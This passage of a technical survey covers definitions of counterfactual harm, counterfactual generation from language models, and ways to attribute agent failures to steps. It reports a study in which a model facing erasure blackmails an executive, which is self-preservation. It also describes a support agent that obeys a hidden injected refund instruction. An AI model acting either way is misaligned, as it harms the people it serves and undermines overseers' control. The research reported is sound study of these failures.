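An action is strictly harmful if another available action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. According to the theorem, for every factual objective there is some change in the environment after which maximising that objective can lead to strictly harmful actions.

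The fifth premise appears only in the proof, but the theorem depends on it. An objective that rewarded only the default action would never lead to strict harm, because the default does no harm relative to itself.

The proof constructs two environments with identical outcome rates. The two non-default actions have equal expected utility, but a different one is more harmful in each environment. A factual objective gives the same scores in both environments, so it must permit the more harmful action in at least one of them.

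The theorem shows that a dangerous change exists, but not that one is likely. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent with a harm-penalised objective never selects a strictly harmful action, but they assume the agent has the true causal model. An agent that learned its model from outcomes alone couldn't tell the two environments apart either, even if its objective penalised harm. A generative model would help only if it added correct causal knowledge from another source.

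When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest penalising the largest harm that the data allow. This protects against underestimating harm, but that maximum is 20 patients in 100 for both treatments, so the agent would have no reason to prefer treatment 1.

### Thefts, cannonballs and golf clubs

Philosophers have found cases in which the counterfactual account seems to give the wrong answer even when everyone knows what would have happened. In cases of pre-emption, one cause acts just before another would have had the same effect. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so the formula gives Alice's theft a harm of zero.

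The same can happen with an AI system. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that must choose between two camps it can't tell apart. One holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees. They would have died anyway, but most people would say the drone harmed them.

Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption by following only some of the paths from an action to its outcome. To assess Alice's theft, they change what Alice did but keep what Eve actually did, which was to steal nothing. Bob keeps his clubs in that scenario, so Alice harmed him.

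Beckers and colleagues build a similar step into their definition of causation. An action caused an outcome if a different action would have changed the outcome while some other facts stayed as they actually were. They add a default utility, the level of well-being against which they judge the outcome. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The person's actual utility is below the default utility.
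- The action, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

The action is strictly harmful if it also meets a third condition, that the alternative would not actually have led to something even worse. "Strictly harmful" has a different meaning here than in the theorem.

Their account explains why a fatal heart attack harms Batman even though a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. The cannonball did not kill him, and if we keep that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives.

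Pre-emption creates a problem for generated counterfactuals that greater accuracy can't solve. If Alice had not stolen the clubs, Eve would have, and an accurate counterfactual would include Eve's theft. To conclude that Alice harmed Bob, an analyst has to tell the model to assume that Eve doesn't steal the clubs either, which means asking for a scenario that would not have happened. The same applies if an agent deletes a file that a scheduled job would have deleted ten minutes later.

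Overdetermination is harder for both accounts. Suppose two agents delete a customer database at the same moment, and either deletion alone would have been enough. The counterfactual formula gives each agent a harm of zero. Restricting the paths doesn't help, because neither deletion works through the other. On the causal account, neither deletion is a cause by itself, since changing one while holding the other fixed still leaves the database lost. But the two deletions together are a cause, and each is part of it. The counterfactual formula can also assign harm to the pair if the analyst treats them as a single action. Neither definition provides a rule for dividing the harm between the agents, though a company running many copies of the same agent might need one.

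Other cases involve failing to benefit someone. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it seems odd to say that Batman harmed him. Richens and colleagues avoid this verdict by making "no gift" the default action, and Beckers and colleagues do so by setting the default utility at Robin's well-being without clubs. Either default would change if Robin had paid for the clubs. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a customer who leaves no tip may harm a waiter in the United States but not in a European country where nobody expects one. As with baselines for impact measures, a prediction can't determine what the default should be.

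A similar question arises when a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle and its driver, Bob, is allowed ten seconds to take control. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Beckers and colleagues assign a utility of 1 to no injury, 0.5 to the injury from the fence and 0 to the worse injury from hitting the vehicle. If the car's only alternative was to carry on, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right and alerting him counts as an option, the car strictly harmed him.

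The counterfactual formula gives a harm of 0 if the default was to carry on, and 0.5 if the default was to alert Bob and he is right. A driving simulator might help establish whether he could have reacted in time, but not whether the car should have alerted him.

### What each side says against the other

Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can never count as harmful on the counterfactual account. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction to the drug, the guideline treatment seems the obvious default, so by the formula it did no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, and that someone who wants to know what the drug did should compare it with no treatment.

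Beckers and colleagues also complain that the freedom to choose paths lets an analyst tailor the verdict. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers already make the same choice when they measure a treatment's effect along particular paths. This is true, but it doesn't explain which paths to choose in a new case.

Richens and colleagues argue in return that too many actions count as harmful under the causal account. In one of their examples, an officer can swim out to rescue a drowning soldier. If he does, one enemy sniper will shoot the soldier, and if he doesn't, a second sniper will. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. The officer could not have saved him. But under the causal account, we can hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier.

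Beckers and colleagues extended their account to degrees of harm in *Quantifying Harm* (2022). According to Richens and colleagues, the extended measure compares each outcome with the best that any alternative could have achieved. It gives the two treatments the same harm, because 20 patients in 100 die on each and 16 of those 20 would have lived on the other. This may be a fair measure of missed opportunities, but it hides the fact that some of the patients who die on treatment 2 would have lived without any treatment.

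The causal account seems better for identifying who caused an injury, and the counterfactual formula for comparing treatments before anyone takes them. Both require someone to supply the causal model and a default.

### Whether decisions need counterfactuals at all

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000) that people choosing between actions don't need individual counterfactuals. A doctor needs to know how likely each outcome is under each treatment, and experiments can measure this for each treatment separately. They can't show how the same patient would have responded to both treatments at once, so any conclusion that depends on how those two responses are paired rests on an assumption nobody can test. Dawid also objected to what he called fatalism, the assumption that a patient's response to every treatment is settled before anyone chooses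 one.

A sceptic could apply this view to the two treatments. If doctors had a test for patients who would recover untreated, a trial among those patients would show treatment 2 lowering survival from 100% to 80%. If they had a test for the allergy, they could give treatment 2 to patients without the allergy and treatment 1 to the rest, and 96% of all patients would survive. These are ordinary outcome rates in groups that doctors could identify with the tests. Without a test, every patient has an 80% chance of survival on either treatment, and a patient who cares only about surviving has no reason to prefer one.

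In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) distinguish counterfactual harm, which depends on response types that nobody can measure, from interventionist harm, which depends only on what experiments can observe. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl had strongly objected to the idea that a rational decision-maker might consider only interventionist harm. Sarvet and Stensrud reply with a general result that the two analyses always agree on whether there is harm. They conclude that supporters and opponents of counterfactuals will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

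That last qualification matters because an agent with a harm penalty prefers treatment 1, while an agent that only compares survival rates is indifferent. Whether to penalise harm is controversial, and agreement on other points doesn't settle it.

Counterfactual harm can also make a decision rule inconsistent. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) considers treatments for latent tuberculosis and uses a simple rule: switch to a new treatment if the chance of benefit is at least as large as the chance of harm. With three treatments, such a rule can go round in a circle. Suppose patients fall into three equally large groups that nobody can tell apart:

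| | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Good result | Fair result | Poor result |
| Group 2 | Poor result | Good result | Fair result |
| Group 3 | Fair result | Poor result | Good result |

Two thirds of patients would do better on A than on B, two thirds on B than on C, and two thirds on C than on A. A doctor who followed the rule would therefore switch from B to A, then to C, then back to B, and so on forever, even though a trial would show identical results for all three treatments. The harm-penalised utility avoids this cycle as long as the default stays fixed, because it then gives each treatment a single score.

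These arguments are strong for future decisions, but weaker when someone wants to assign blame or pay compensation for something that has already happened. Dawid himself distinguished whether aspirin will help a headache from whether aspirin made a headache go away. He accepted that counterfactuals are relevant to the second question, but warned that the answer may remain ambiguous even with unlimited data.

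Beckers and colleagues give an example that raises both questions. A hospital uses an AI system that is better than human doctors at finding brain tumours on scans. It misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The hospital argues that using the system was the best policy, while the family argues that a human would probably have found this tumour. Both may be right, and the system's average accuracy doesn't show whether a human would have found this one. *Do the math*, an article on rare diseases that Pearl co-wrote, treats what would have happened to a particular patient as a basic question for personalised medicine.

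This reply explains why people want individual counterfactuals, but it doesn't make them easier to obtain. In the hospital's case, radiologists who don't know the outcome could reread the same scan, and their readings would be real evidence. The shop has no equivalent check, so a court might have to work with a range of probabilities. Alternatively, a company might agree in advance to compensate customers for every order lost after an agent intervenes, whether or not the order would have survived otherwise.

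### Inferring an AI's own view of harm

Blame often depends on what someone expected as well as on what they did. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how much an observer can infer about an AI's expectations from its behaviour. It assumes that the AI acts as if guided by a structural causal model, that it chooses whatever maximises expected utility in that model, and that the model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the training environment.

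They define a counterfactual harm gap, which is the harm that a decision would do relative to a default according to the AI's own model. If utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this is the chance, in the AI's model, that the default would succeed and the decision would fail. Let s be the success rate of the decision and s₀ that of the default. The gap then has the same limits as the chance that a restart causes a loss, rewritten in terms of success rates:

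max(0, s₀ − s) ≤ harm gap ≤ min(s₀, 1 − s)

The theorem as printed gives different limits, max(0, s + s₀ − 1) and min(s, s₀), which bound the chance that both the decision and the default would succeed. They would put the harm from each of the two treatments between 30% and 50%, when the true figures are 0% for one and 10% for the other. The corrected limits follow from the quantity that Bellot and colleagues derive in their proof.

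The corrected limits for either treatment are 0 and 20%. An AI that prescribes treatment 2 could therefore believe that the treatment harms nobody, or that every patient who dies would have lived without it. We could not tell which it believes from its prescriptions, no matter how many we observed.

The lower limit is above zero only if the default succeeds more often than the decision. In that case, an AI that maximises expected utility would choose the default if it could. So when such an AI prefers a decision to the default, its behaviour in the training environment can never prove that it expected to do harm, though it can show that the expected harm was small. For example, if the decision fails in 1% of cases, the AI can't expect it to do harm in more than 1%.

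Behaviour reveals even less about whether an AI considers its decisions fair. Bellot and colleagues measure this by how much expected utility would change if a person had belonged to a different group. Any behaviour is compatible with both perfect fairness and a large degree of unfairness.

The limits also depend on the observer recording success at the goal the AI actually pursues. An AI trained to improve a patient's test results may have learned to pursue something that usually, but not always, accompanies better results. The observer would then calculate harm to a goal the AI doesn't have. Bellot and colleagues hope their results will strengthen the case for working out what world model an AI uses, because its behaviour leaves so much undetermined.

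## Generating what a language-model agent would have done

The events after the restart depended on the servers, the customers and the agent. The agent read the new error messages and decided whether to restart anything else and whether to wake an engineer. If it had left the server running, it would have read different messages and might have chosen differently, and those choices would have affected how many orders the shop lost.

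The agent is itself a generative model, so the shop can run it to see what it would have done that night and doesn't need another model to imitate it. An engineer who has kept the same model, instructions and settings can edit the log, give it to the agent and see what it does next. Backtracking is also less of a problem here. If the agent would have inferred from the edited log that the server was healthy, that inference belongs in an account of what the agent would have done, even though it would distort a forecast about the server.

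### Why sampling settles the average but not the case

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software called a sampler uses those probabilities to pick one at random. An engineer can measure the edit's average effect on the agent's behaviour by running the agent 1,000 times from the original log and 1,000 times from the edited one. The comparison is not confounded, because the engineer chose the edit.

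Each of these runs draws new random numbers, so they don't show what would have happened in the original run. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that says its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue with new random numbers, it might just thank the user for asking. To find out what the original answer would have become, the sampler has to reuse the original random numbers. The model might then add that purple is the colour of lavender.

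Suppose the agent had to choose between token A, which restarts a second server, and token B, which calls an engineer. It gave A a probability of 0.6 and chose it. After the edit, A and B are equally likely. What is the chance that the agent would have chosen B?

The sampler could work by drawing a number u between 0 and 1 and picking A if u is below A's probability. In that case, u was below 0.6, because the agent chose A. If the sampler had used the same u after the edit, the chance of the agent choosing B would have been one sixth, because u would have to be between 0.5 and 0.6. If it had drawn a new number, the chance would have been one half. If it had used 1 − u, the chance would have been five sixths, because the agent would have chosen B whenever u was below 0.5.

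| Noise after the edit | Share choosing A before the edit | Share choosing A after the edit | Chance that an agent that chose A would have chosen B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 60% | 50% | 1/6 |
| Redrawn | 60% | 50% | 1/2 |
| Reversed | 60% | 50% | 5/6 |

Sampling cannot distinguish these cases, because it measures only the middle two columns. As with the shift and mirror models, the data determine each set of outcomes but not how outcomes in one set pair with those in the other. One sixth and five sixths are also the lowest and highest values that the probabilities allow.

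Ordinary software can come close to reversed noise. Suppose a sampler always lists the most likely token first and picks it if u, a uniform random number between 0 and 1, is below its probability. If A originally had a probability of 60% and the edit raised B to 51%, B would move to the top of the list. With u held fixed, an agent that had chosen A would switch to B with a probability of 0.51/0.6, or 85%.

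The pairing matters less when an edit greatly changes the agent's behaviour. If A had a probability of 99% before the edit and B has 99% after it, an agent that chose A would have switched to B with a probability of at least 98.9% under any pairing. An engineer can calculate the range of possible values from the probabilities alone, and the choice of noise is a concern only when that range is wide.

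### The Gumbel-max model

If a sampler uses a single random number to choose among more than two tokens, the answer also depends on the order in which it lists them. Suppose the agent's probabilities were 40% for restarting, 40% for waiting and 20% for calling an engineer, and the edit changes them to 20%, 40% and 40%. The agent waited. If the sampler lists the options in that order, there is a 50% chance that the agent would have called an engineer instead. If it lists waiting first, the agent would certainly still have waited.

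Michael Oberst and David Sontag introduced a model without this defect in 2019, for studying sequences of decisions. Chatzi and colleagues applied it to language models, as did Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. This Gumbel-max model gives every token t its own noise value gₜ and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the t with the largest value of log pₜ + gₜ

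Here pₜ is the token's probability. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose shape makes each token's chance of having the highest total exactly pₜ. To generate a counterfactual, the engineer recomputes the probabilities after the edit, reuses the original noise and again picks the token with the highest total.

Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes almost no memory, so they can recreate the noise later. Ravfogel and colleagues work with text whose noise wasn't saved, and infer it from the tokens. At each position, they draw a total for the chosen token, then draw a total for every other token, conditional on its being lower than the chosen token's. Subtracting log pₜ from each total gives noise values that could have produced the text. Many sets of noise values could have produced the same text, so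 the method gives a probability distribution over counterfactuals.

In the two-token example, the edit raises B's score by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, relative to A's. B therefore overtakes A only if it originally lost by less than 0.41, which has a probability of one sixth. In the three-option example, the Gumbel-max model also gives a one-sixth chance that the agent would have called an engineer, regardless of the order in which the sampler lists the options.

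The main argument for the model is that it has a property Oberst and Sontag called counterfactual stability, which means that the agent switches to another token only if the edit raised that token's probability by a larger factor than the chosen token's. This property alone implies the answer of one sixth when there are two tokens, but not when there are three or more, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other stable models were found later. They justify the Gumbel version by assuming that every option has a fixed score plus independent noise from the same distribution, as in a 1927 model of human choice. Under that assumption, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities. They describe this justification as an appeal to precedent, which is a reason to adopt a convention but not evidence about any particular agent.

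The shop could perhaps avoid the issue by installing a Gumbel-max sampler and saving the noise, since the software would then determine what the agent would have written after an edit. Those answers would be reproducible, but they seem a poor basis for blame because they depend on the choice of sampler. If the shop had installed a different sampler with the same probabilities, the agent would be to blame for different things.

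### What shared noise produces

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure and loses everyone she loves. They then changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. With new sampling noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence stayed the same word for word, but Maeve was eventually reunited with her lost love, even though her name has nothing to do with the plot.

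Across 4,000 edited answers to ordinary questions, reusing the noise kept the text closer to the original than drawing new noise did. A sampler that used one random number per token also kept the text closer, but not as close as the Gumbel-max model did. These results confirm that the method works as designed, but closeness to the original doesn't show that a counterfactual is right.

Ravfogel and colleagues edited the model instead of its input, as the shop would need to do to ask what an updated version of its agent would have done. They altered GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris. Of the counterfactual sentences generated with the inferred noise, 55% mentioned Rome and 45% still mentioned Paris. The edit also had side effects. In one sentence, the Louvre's location changed from Paris to Rome, but its founding date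 also changed from 1308 to 1108 and its founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian.

### Bears, lions and the meaning of a choice

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* argues that tokens are the wrong thing to hold steady. In its example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the animal. Inferring the noise behind the token "2" makes "2" more likely in the jungle as well, so the method predicts that the agent would face the lion, even though its choice to hide from the bear showed caution.

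The shop could have the same problem with a command such as "restart server 2" if server 2 does a different job in the edited log. Even without numbered options, an agent can express one decision in hundreds of ways, and the noise behind its wording carries little information about the decision.

The proposed method adds a variable for what the action means, such as cautious or courageous. It infers the noise behind the meaning, uses this to predict what the agent's choice would mean in the new situation, and picks an action with that meaning. Actions with the same meaning keep the relative probabilities the agent would ordinarily give them. The method needs only samples from the agent, so it also works on commercial models whose probabilities are hidden.

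The paper illustrates this with scenes from the MACHIAVELLI text adventures, where the labels for ethical violations serve as meanings. In one scene, the agent picked option 0, which caused physical harm. In the next scene, the new method raised the probability of harmful options, while the token method raised the probability of whichever option was now numbered 0. The next scene also had an extra option, and the original choice provided no noise for it.

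Two larger tests measured how often the most likely meaning changed:

| Test | Meaning | Changed with the new method | Changed with the token method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 biographies, after altering GPT2-XL to write about women | Profession | 4% | 40% |
| Reddit comments by GPT2-XL, after changing a word in the prompt | Emotion | 2% | 32% |
| Reddit comments by Llama 3.2 1B, after the same kind of change | Emotion | 5% | 37% |

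When another language model chose the categories, the new method's rates rose to between 12% and 41%, still well below the token method's.

These numbers measure whether the method preserved the feature it was told to preserve, not whether that feature should stay the same. Chatzi and colleagues used counterfactual text to look for bias, and found that a model moved fictional Asian Americans from technical jobs towards the humanities when their race was changed to Black. An auditor who kept each person's profession the same would have hidden this evidence.

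Working with meanings instead of tokens doesn't solve the pairing problem either. If an agent is cautious 60% of the time in the woods and 50% of the time in the jungle, the chance that an agent that was cautious in the woods would have been courageous in the jungle is again anywhere from one sixth to five sixths. The paper proves that its counterfactuals average out to the agent's ordinary behaviour in the new situation, but this is true whether the noise is shared, redrawn or reversed. The method's advantage is that the engineer has to name the feature that makes two choices alike, so other people can dispute it.

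### Resampling an agent's reasoning

Most current agents write out their reasoning before they act, so an engineer may want to know which thought led to the restart. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) cut a model's reasoning off at each sentence and generated 100 continuations that included the sentence and 100 that replaced it. They discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original sentence, then measured how far the final answers differed. In 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems by one model, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered most. Calculations mattered less, because the plan usually determined which calculations followed.

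This measures the average effect of a sentence, given everything before it. It avoids assumptions about shared noise because it doesn't estimate how the original run would have turned out.

A model can also repeat a deleted thought later in its reasoning. In *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a model learns from company emails that an executive will erase it at 5 pm and that he is having an affair. In some runs it decides to blackmail him. The researchers resampled each sentence of the reasoning until its content did not reappear, then compared the outcomes of runs with and without it. Statements about survival disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on blackmail, while sentences that planned the threat had a larger effect.

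Keeping only the runs in which a thought never returns selects them by what happened after the edit, which is partly conditioning. For example, a model that accepts its shutdown will probably mention survival less often. This selection would normally exaggerate the effect of the survival statements, so it probably doesn't explain why the effect was so small. But Macar and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not match its internal processes, so self-preservation could still have played a part.

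They also compared edits by origin. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and the like into the same reasoning. They wrote these sentences by hand, copied them from elsewhere or sampled them from the model at that point. Handwritten and copied sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail, while some of the sampled ones eliminated it. After 25% of the handwritten sentences and 11% of the sampled ones, the model continued as if nothing had been inserted. Sampled sentences may also be more specific to the situation, which could account for some of the difference.

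An engineer who types "leave the server running" into the agent's reasoning may therefore learn mainly how the agent reacts to a sentence it would not have written. Sampling avoids this problem only if the agent sometimes writes the thought without being prompted. If its reasoning never mentions calling an engineer, sampling can't show what it would have done after considering that option.

Small edits to reasoning can also fail to change the outcome because the reasoning contains redundant information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that after a change to one important step, a model could often recover the answer from the others. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent had to decide which log files to move, and some files were locked. When the agent was given reasoning it had written for a version of the task with a different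 lock, it moved different files. Rewriting only the explicit statements about the lock changed the move in only one pair of cases. An engineer who had tried only the smaller edit might have concluded that the reasoning did not affect the agent's choice.

Reading a model's reasoning cannot replace these experiments. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes two sentences from one model's solution that each suggest a possible error in its work. One had no effect on the chance that the model would reach its final answer, and the other raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Language models that estimated the importance of steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but much worse than the resampled results would have allowed. The reasoning came from fairly small models solving mathematics problems, so the gap may differ for today's agents.

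### A guarantee for generated reports

Resampling covers only the agent, but the mobile-network experiment by Farzaneh and colleagues also covers the system the agent acts on. Their method reuses the agent's saved Gumbel noise, but has to infer the mobile network's hidden conditions. To do this, the researchers ran their simulator many times under known conditions and trained a neural network to infer those conditions from the agent's actions and the results. The agent then wrote a report on each simulated outcome. A language model compared these reports, and reports from a fresh run of the "real" network, with the true ones. It picked the reports on simulated outcomes in 92 of 100 cases and the fresh-run reports in the other 8.

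The system can also give the operator a set of reports with a statistical guarantee that at least one is acceptable. It generates reports one at a time, keeps those that score well and differ enough from the ones already kept, and stops once the best score is high enough. Conformal calibration sets the thresholds for these decisions by testing them on cases where the right answer is known. Farzaneh and colleagues count how many sets contain no acceptable report, and approve a group of thresholds only if so few failures would be unlikely with a true failure rate above the target. With a target of 10%, for example, 29 cases without a failure would give 95% confidence in a single group of thresholds, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. If no group passes, the system returns nothing.

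In the tests, the failure rate stayed close to whatever target the researchers set, and the system generated fewer unnecessary reports than one that always produced a fixed number. The guarantee doesn't require an accurate simulator, but with a crude one the system had to generate more reports before it could stop. Prediction errors fell as the simulator became more realistic. Some error remained even when the simulator matched the emulated network's dynamics, because the system still had to estimate the hidden conditions.

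The guarantee covers the average over many cases like those used for calibration. A system with a 10% failure rate could still fail on every unusual outage, the kind people investigate. The guarantee also requires only that at least one report in the set be acceptable. A set could meet this requirement without helping the customer if the orders survive in one report and are lost in another.

The calibration data are the hardest part to obtain. Farzaneh and colleagues produced their true counterfactuals by rerunning the emulator with the same random seed, but even these counterfactuals may depend on how the software assigns random numbers. Chatzi and colleagues note that reusing a seed isn't enough for text once an edit changes the number of tokens. Adding a phone to the network could similarly change which random draw affects which phone.

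The shop has no true counterfactuals for its past outages. It could calibrate the method on a test copy of its servers with simulated customers, but the guarantee would then apply only to outages on the test copy. To extend the guarantee to real outages, the shop would need evidence that the simulated customers and faults behave like real ones.

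## Replaying an agent's run to find the step that caused a failure

Resampling an agent's reasoning shows how its choices would have changed, but the shop also wants to know which choices lost the orders. Finding out requires following a change at one step through to the end of the run, including how the servers and other tools would have responded.

Suppose the agent took 40 steps on the night of the outage. There are three ways to argue that a particular step caused it. A person or a language model can read the log and name the step. A model can predict what would have happened if that step had been different. Or engineers can restore the system to its state just before the step, change the step, and rerun everything from there, which produces an executed counterfactual. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of ways to measure what each step contributes,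 ranks re-execution as the strongest evidence. Re-execution also requires the most resources and is sometimes impossible.

### Naming the step from the transcript

The best-known test of the first method is Who&When, which is built from 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced it in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). A model reads the log of a run and must name the agent and the step responsible for the failure. The right answer is the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method in 2025 named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

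Scores have risen a good deal since then. In August 2026, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* reported a step accuracy of 55.2% on the 126 runs by automatically assembled teams and 29.3% on the 58 much longer runs by hand-built teams, or about 47% overall. Much of the gain seems to come from better models. With the same model, Opus-5, a simple method from 2025 that reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds reaches 42.4% and 25.9%.

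*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that larger models were not consistently more accurate when asked directly for the failing step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was still much better at identifying the responsible agent than the failing step.

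These scores measure agreement with human labels, which are judgements about events that never happened. Three experts spent about 84 hours reading the logs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers and settled those by discussion. They did not run a corrected step to see whether the team would have succeeded.

The definition of a decisive error adds another difficulty. The annotator is supposed to correct the mistake and then imagine the later steps adjusted to be correct too. Read literally, this compares the failed run with one in which the agents make no further mistakes. But an agent that misreads a web page at step 3 might well misread it again at step 5. Correcting only step 3 would then not have prevented this team's failure, even though it would have been enough for a team that made no further mistakes.

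A method can also score well just by favoring steps at a certain position in the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) recommends comparing every method with a guess based only on a step's position. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on existing collections of failures. The last step is usually where the agent gave up. The same guess did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step a replay could confirm.

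Researchers can get better labels by causing failures on purpose. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger collection, Who&When Pro, whose makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. They therefore know which step they changed and what followed. But an inserted error may be easier or harder to find than one an agent makes itself.

### Predicting what a corrected step would have changed

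A model that reads a log can name a suspicious step and also try to work out what correcting it would have achieved. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in two stages. First, a language model lists possible errors, draws a diagram of which steps depended on which, and picks a step that likely caused the failure. A second model then tests that step and its neighbours in the diagram by simulation.

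To test step 12, the system writes corrected versions of the steps and simulates how the run would end with the first 12 corrected and the rest unchanged. It does the same with only the first 11 corrected. The score for step 12 is how much closer correcting it brings the simulated answer to the right one.

In one of the paper's examples, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a short program. The right answer was a backtick, but the team answered "k". At step 8, the web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language. At step 12, another agent made up a solution based on them. The simulation assigned the largest improvement to step 12, so the system identified the made-up solution, rather than the poor search, as the cause of the failure.

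The simulation stage raised step accuracy on Who&When by an average of 1.9 percentage points for the shorter runs and 3.5 points for the longer ones, while the time per case rose from 32 to 300 seconds. The improvement is modest and again reflects closer agreement with the human labels, and nobody ran the corrected steps.

There are two further reasons for caution. The agents wrote the original step 13 in response to the uncorrected step 12, so they probably wouldn't have produced a run that combines a corrected step 12 with the original step 13. The model that writes the corrections is also given the right answer to the task, but an engineer investigating a real outage may not have it.

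### Redrawing one step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that reruns an agent from a chosen step. It treats a run as a structural causal model in which the agent samples each action from its usual probabilities. To test a step, the tool keeps everything before it, has the agent choose that step again, and lets the run continue to the end. It repeats this many times and compares the share of reruns that end badly with the original outcome. It can also force a particular action, change the result of one of the agent's tool calls, edit the agent's history, or replace the agent's model from that step on.

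Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund, and writes a polite confirmation. The refund command only carried out a decision the agent had already made, though someone reading the log might blame that command.

Suppose the agent decides to refund in 40% of attempts and always carries out its decision. Reruns would then produce these results:

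| Step the agent chooses again | Reruns that end in a refund |
|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 40% |
| Deciding to refund | 40% |
| Issuing the refund | 100% |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% |

The lookup appears to matter as much as the decision, although it had nothing to do with the refund. When the agent repeats the lookup, it also makes every later choice again, including the decision, so we can't tell from the size of the effect which of the two steps was responsible.

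Shah's solution is a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step where a new choice still makes a statistically clear difference to the outcome. In the table, that step is the decision to refund.

The rule identifies the last chance to save the run, which may come long after the mistake. For example, an agent might fail to read the refund policy at step 5 but still have a chance to notice the problem at step 39. The rule will select step 39 if the engineer pays for enough reruns to detect the effect there, and an earlier step otherwise.

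Redrawing also can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the shop's agent always restarts a server when it sees a certain warning, it will restart the server again when the step is redrawn, and the restart will look harmless. The engineer then has to force a different action, which requires deciding what the agent should have done instead.

Like resampled reasoning, these reruns measure an average effect, not how this particular run would have continued. Shah notes that sharing random numbers between runs would help isolate a step's direct effect, but that this is hard once the agent's texts diverge.

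### Sharing responsibility between steps

Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose the shop loses orders only if the agent both restarts the server and deletes the backup. Changing either step while keeping the other would prevent the loss, so each step seems fully responsible when tested alone. Adding the two effects would count the same loss twice.

Shah handles such cases with the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The tool starts with no step fixed, then fixes the agent's actual choices one at a time, letting the agent choose again at the other steps. Each step's credit is how much fixing it raises the chance of failure, averaged over every order in which the tool could fix the steps.

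Shah tested this on a simulated run with a known answer. The run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and a third step has no effect. The figures in the paper imply that each of the first two goes wrong 30% of the time when the tool redraws it. The chance of failure is therefore 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% if neither is fixed, 30% if one is, and 100% if both are. The first step's share is the average of what it adds when fixed first and when fixed second:

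½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1.00 − 0.30)] = 0.455

The second step gets the same share, and the two shares add up to 0.91, the whole difference between 9% and 100%. The tool estimated 0.44 for the first step, 0.45 for the second and about 0 for the third, for a total of 0.909. Redrawing one step at a time would give 0.70 for the second step and 0.91 for the first, because redrawing the first also redraws the second. Those effects add up to 1.61, which is more than the total difference of 0.91.

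The definitions of harm left open how responsible each agent is when two agents delete the same database at the same moment. The Shapley value assigns each agent half of the responsibility because the method's rules treat interchangeable contributors alike. A court could accept the same facts and still hold both agents' owners liable for the full loss.

These tests show that the calculation works when the causal structure is known, but Shah validated it only on simulated models, so they don't show how well it works on real agents. Long runs have too many possible orders to try them all, so the tool samples some and reports how uncertain the result is. It leaves out real tools with side effects, and its demonstrations use harmless imitations instead.

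### Repairs that nobody ran

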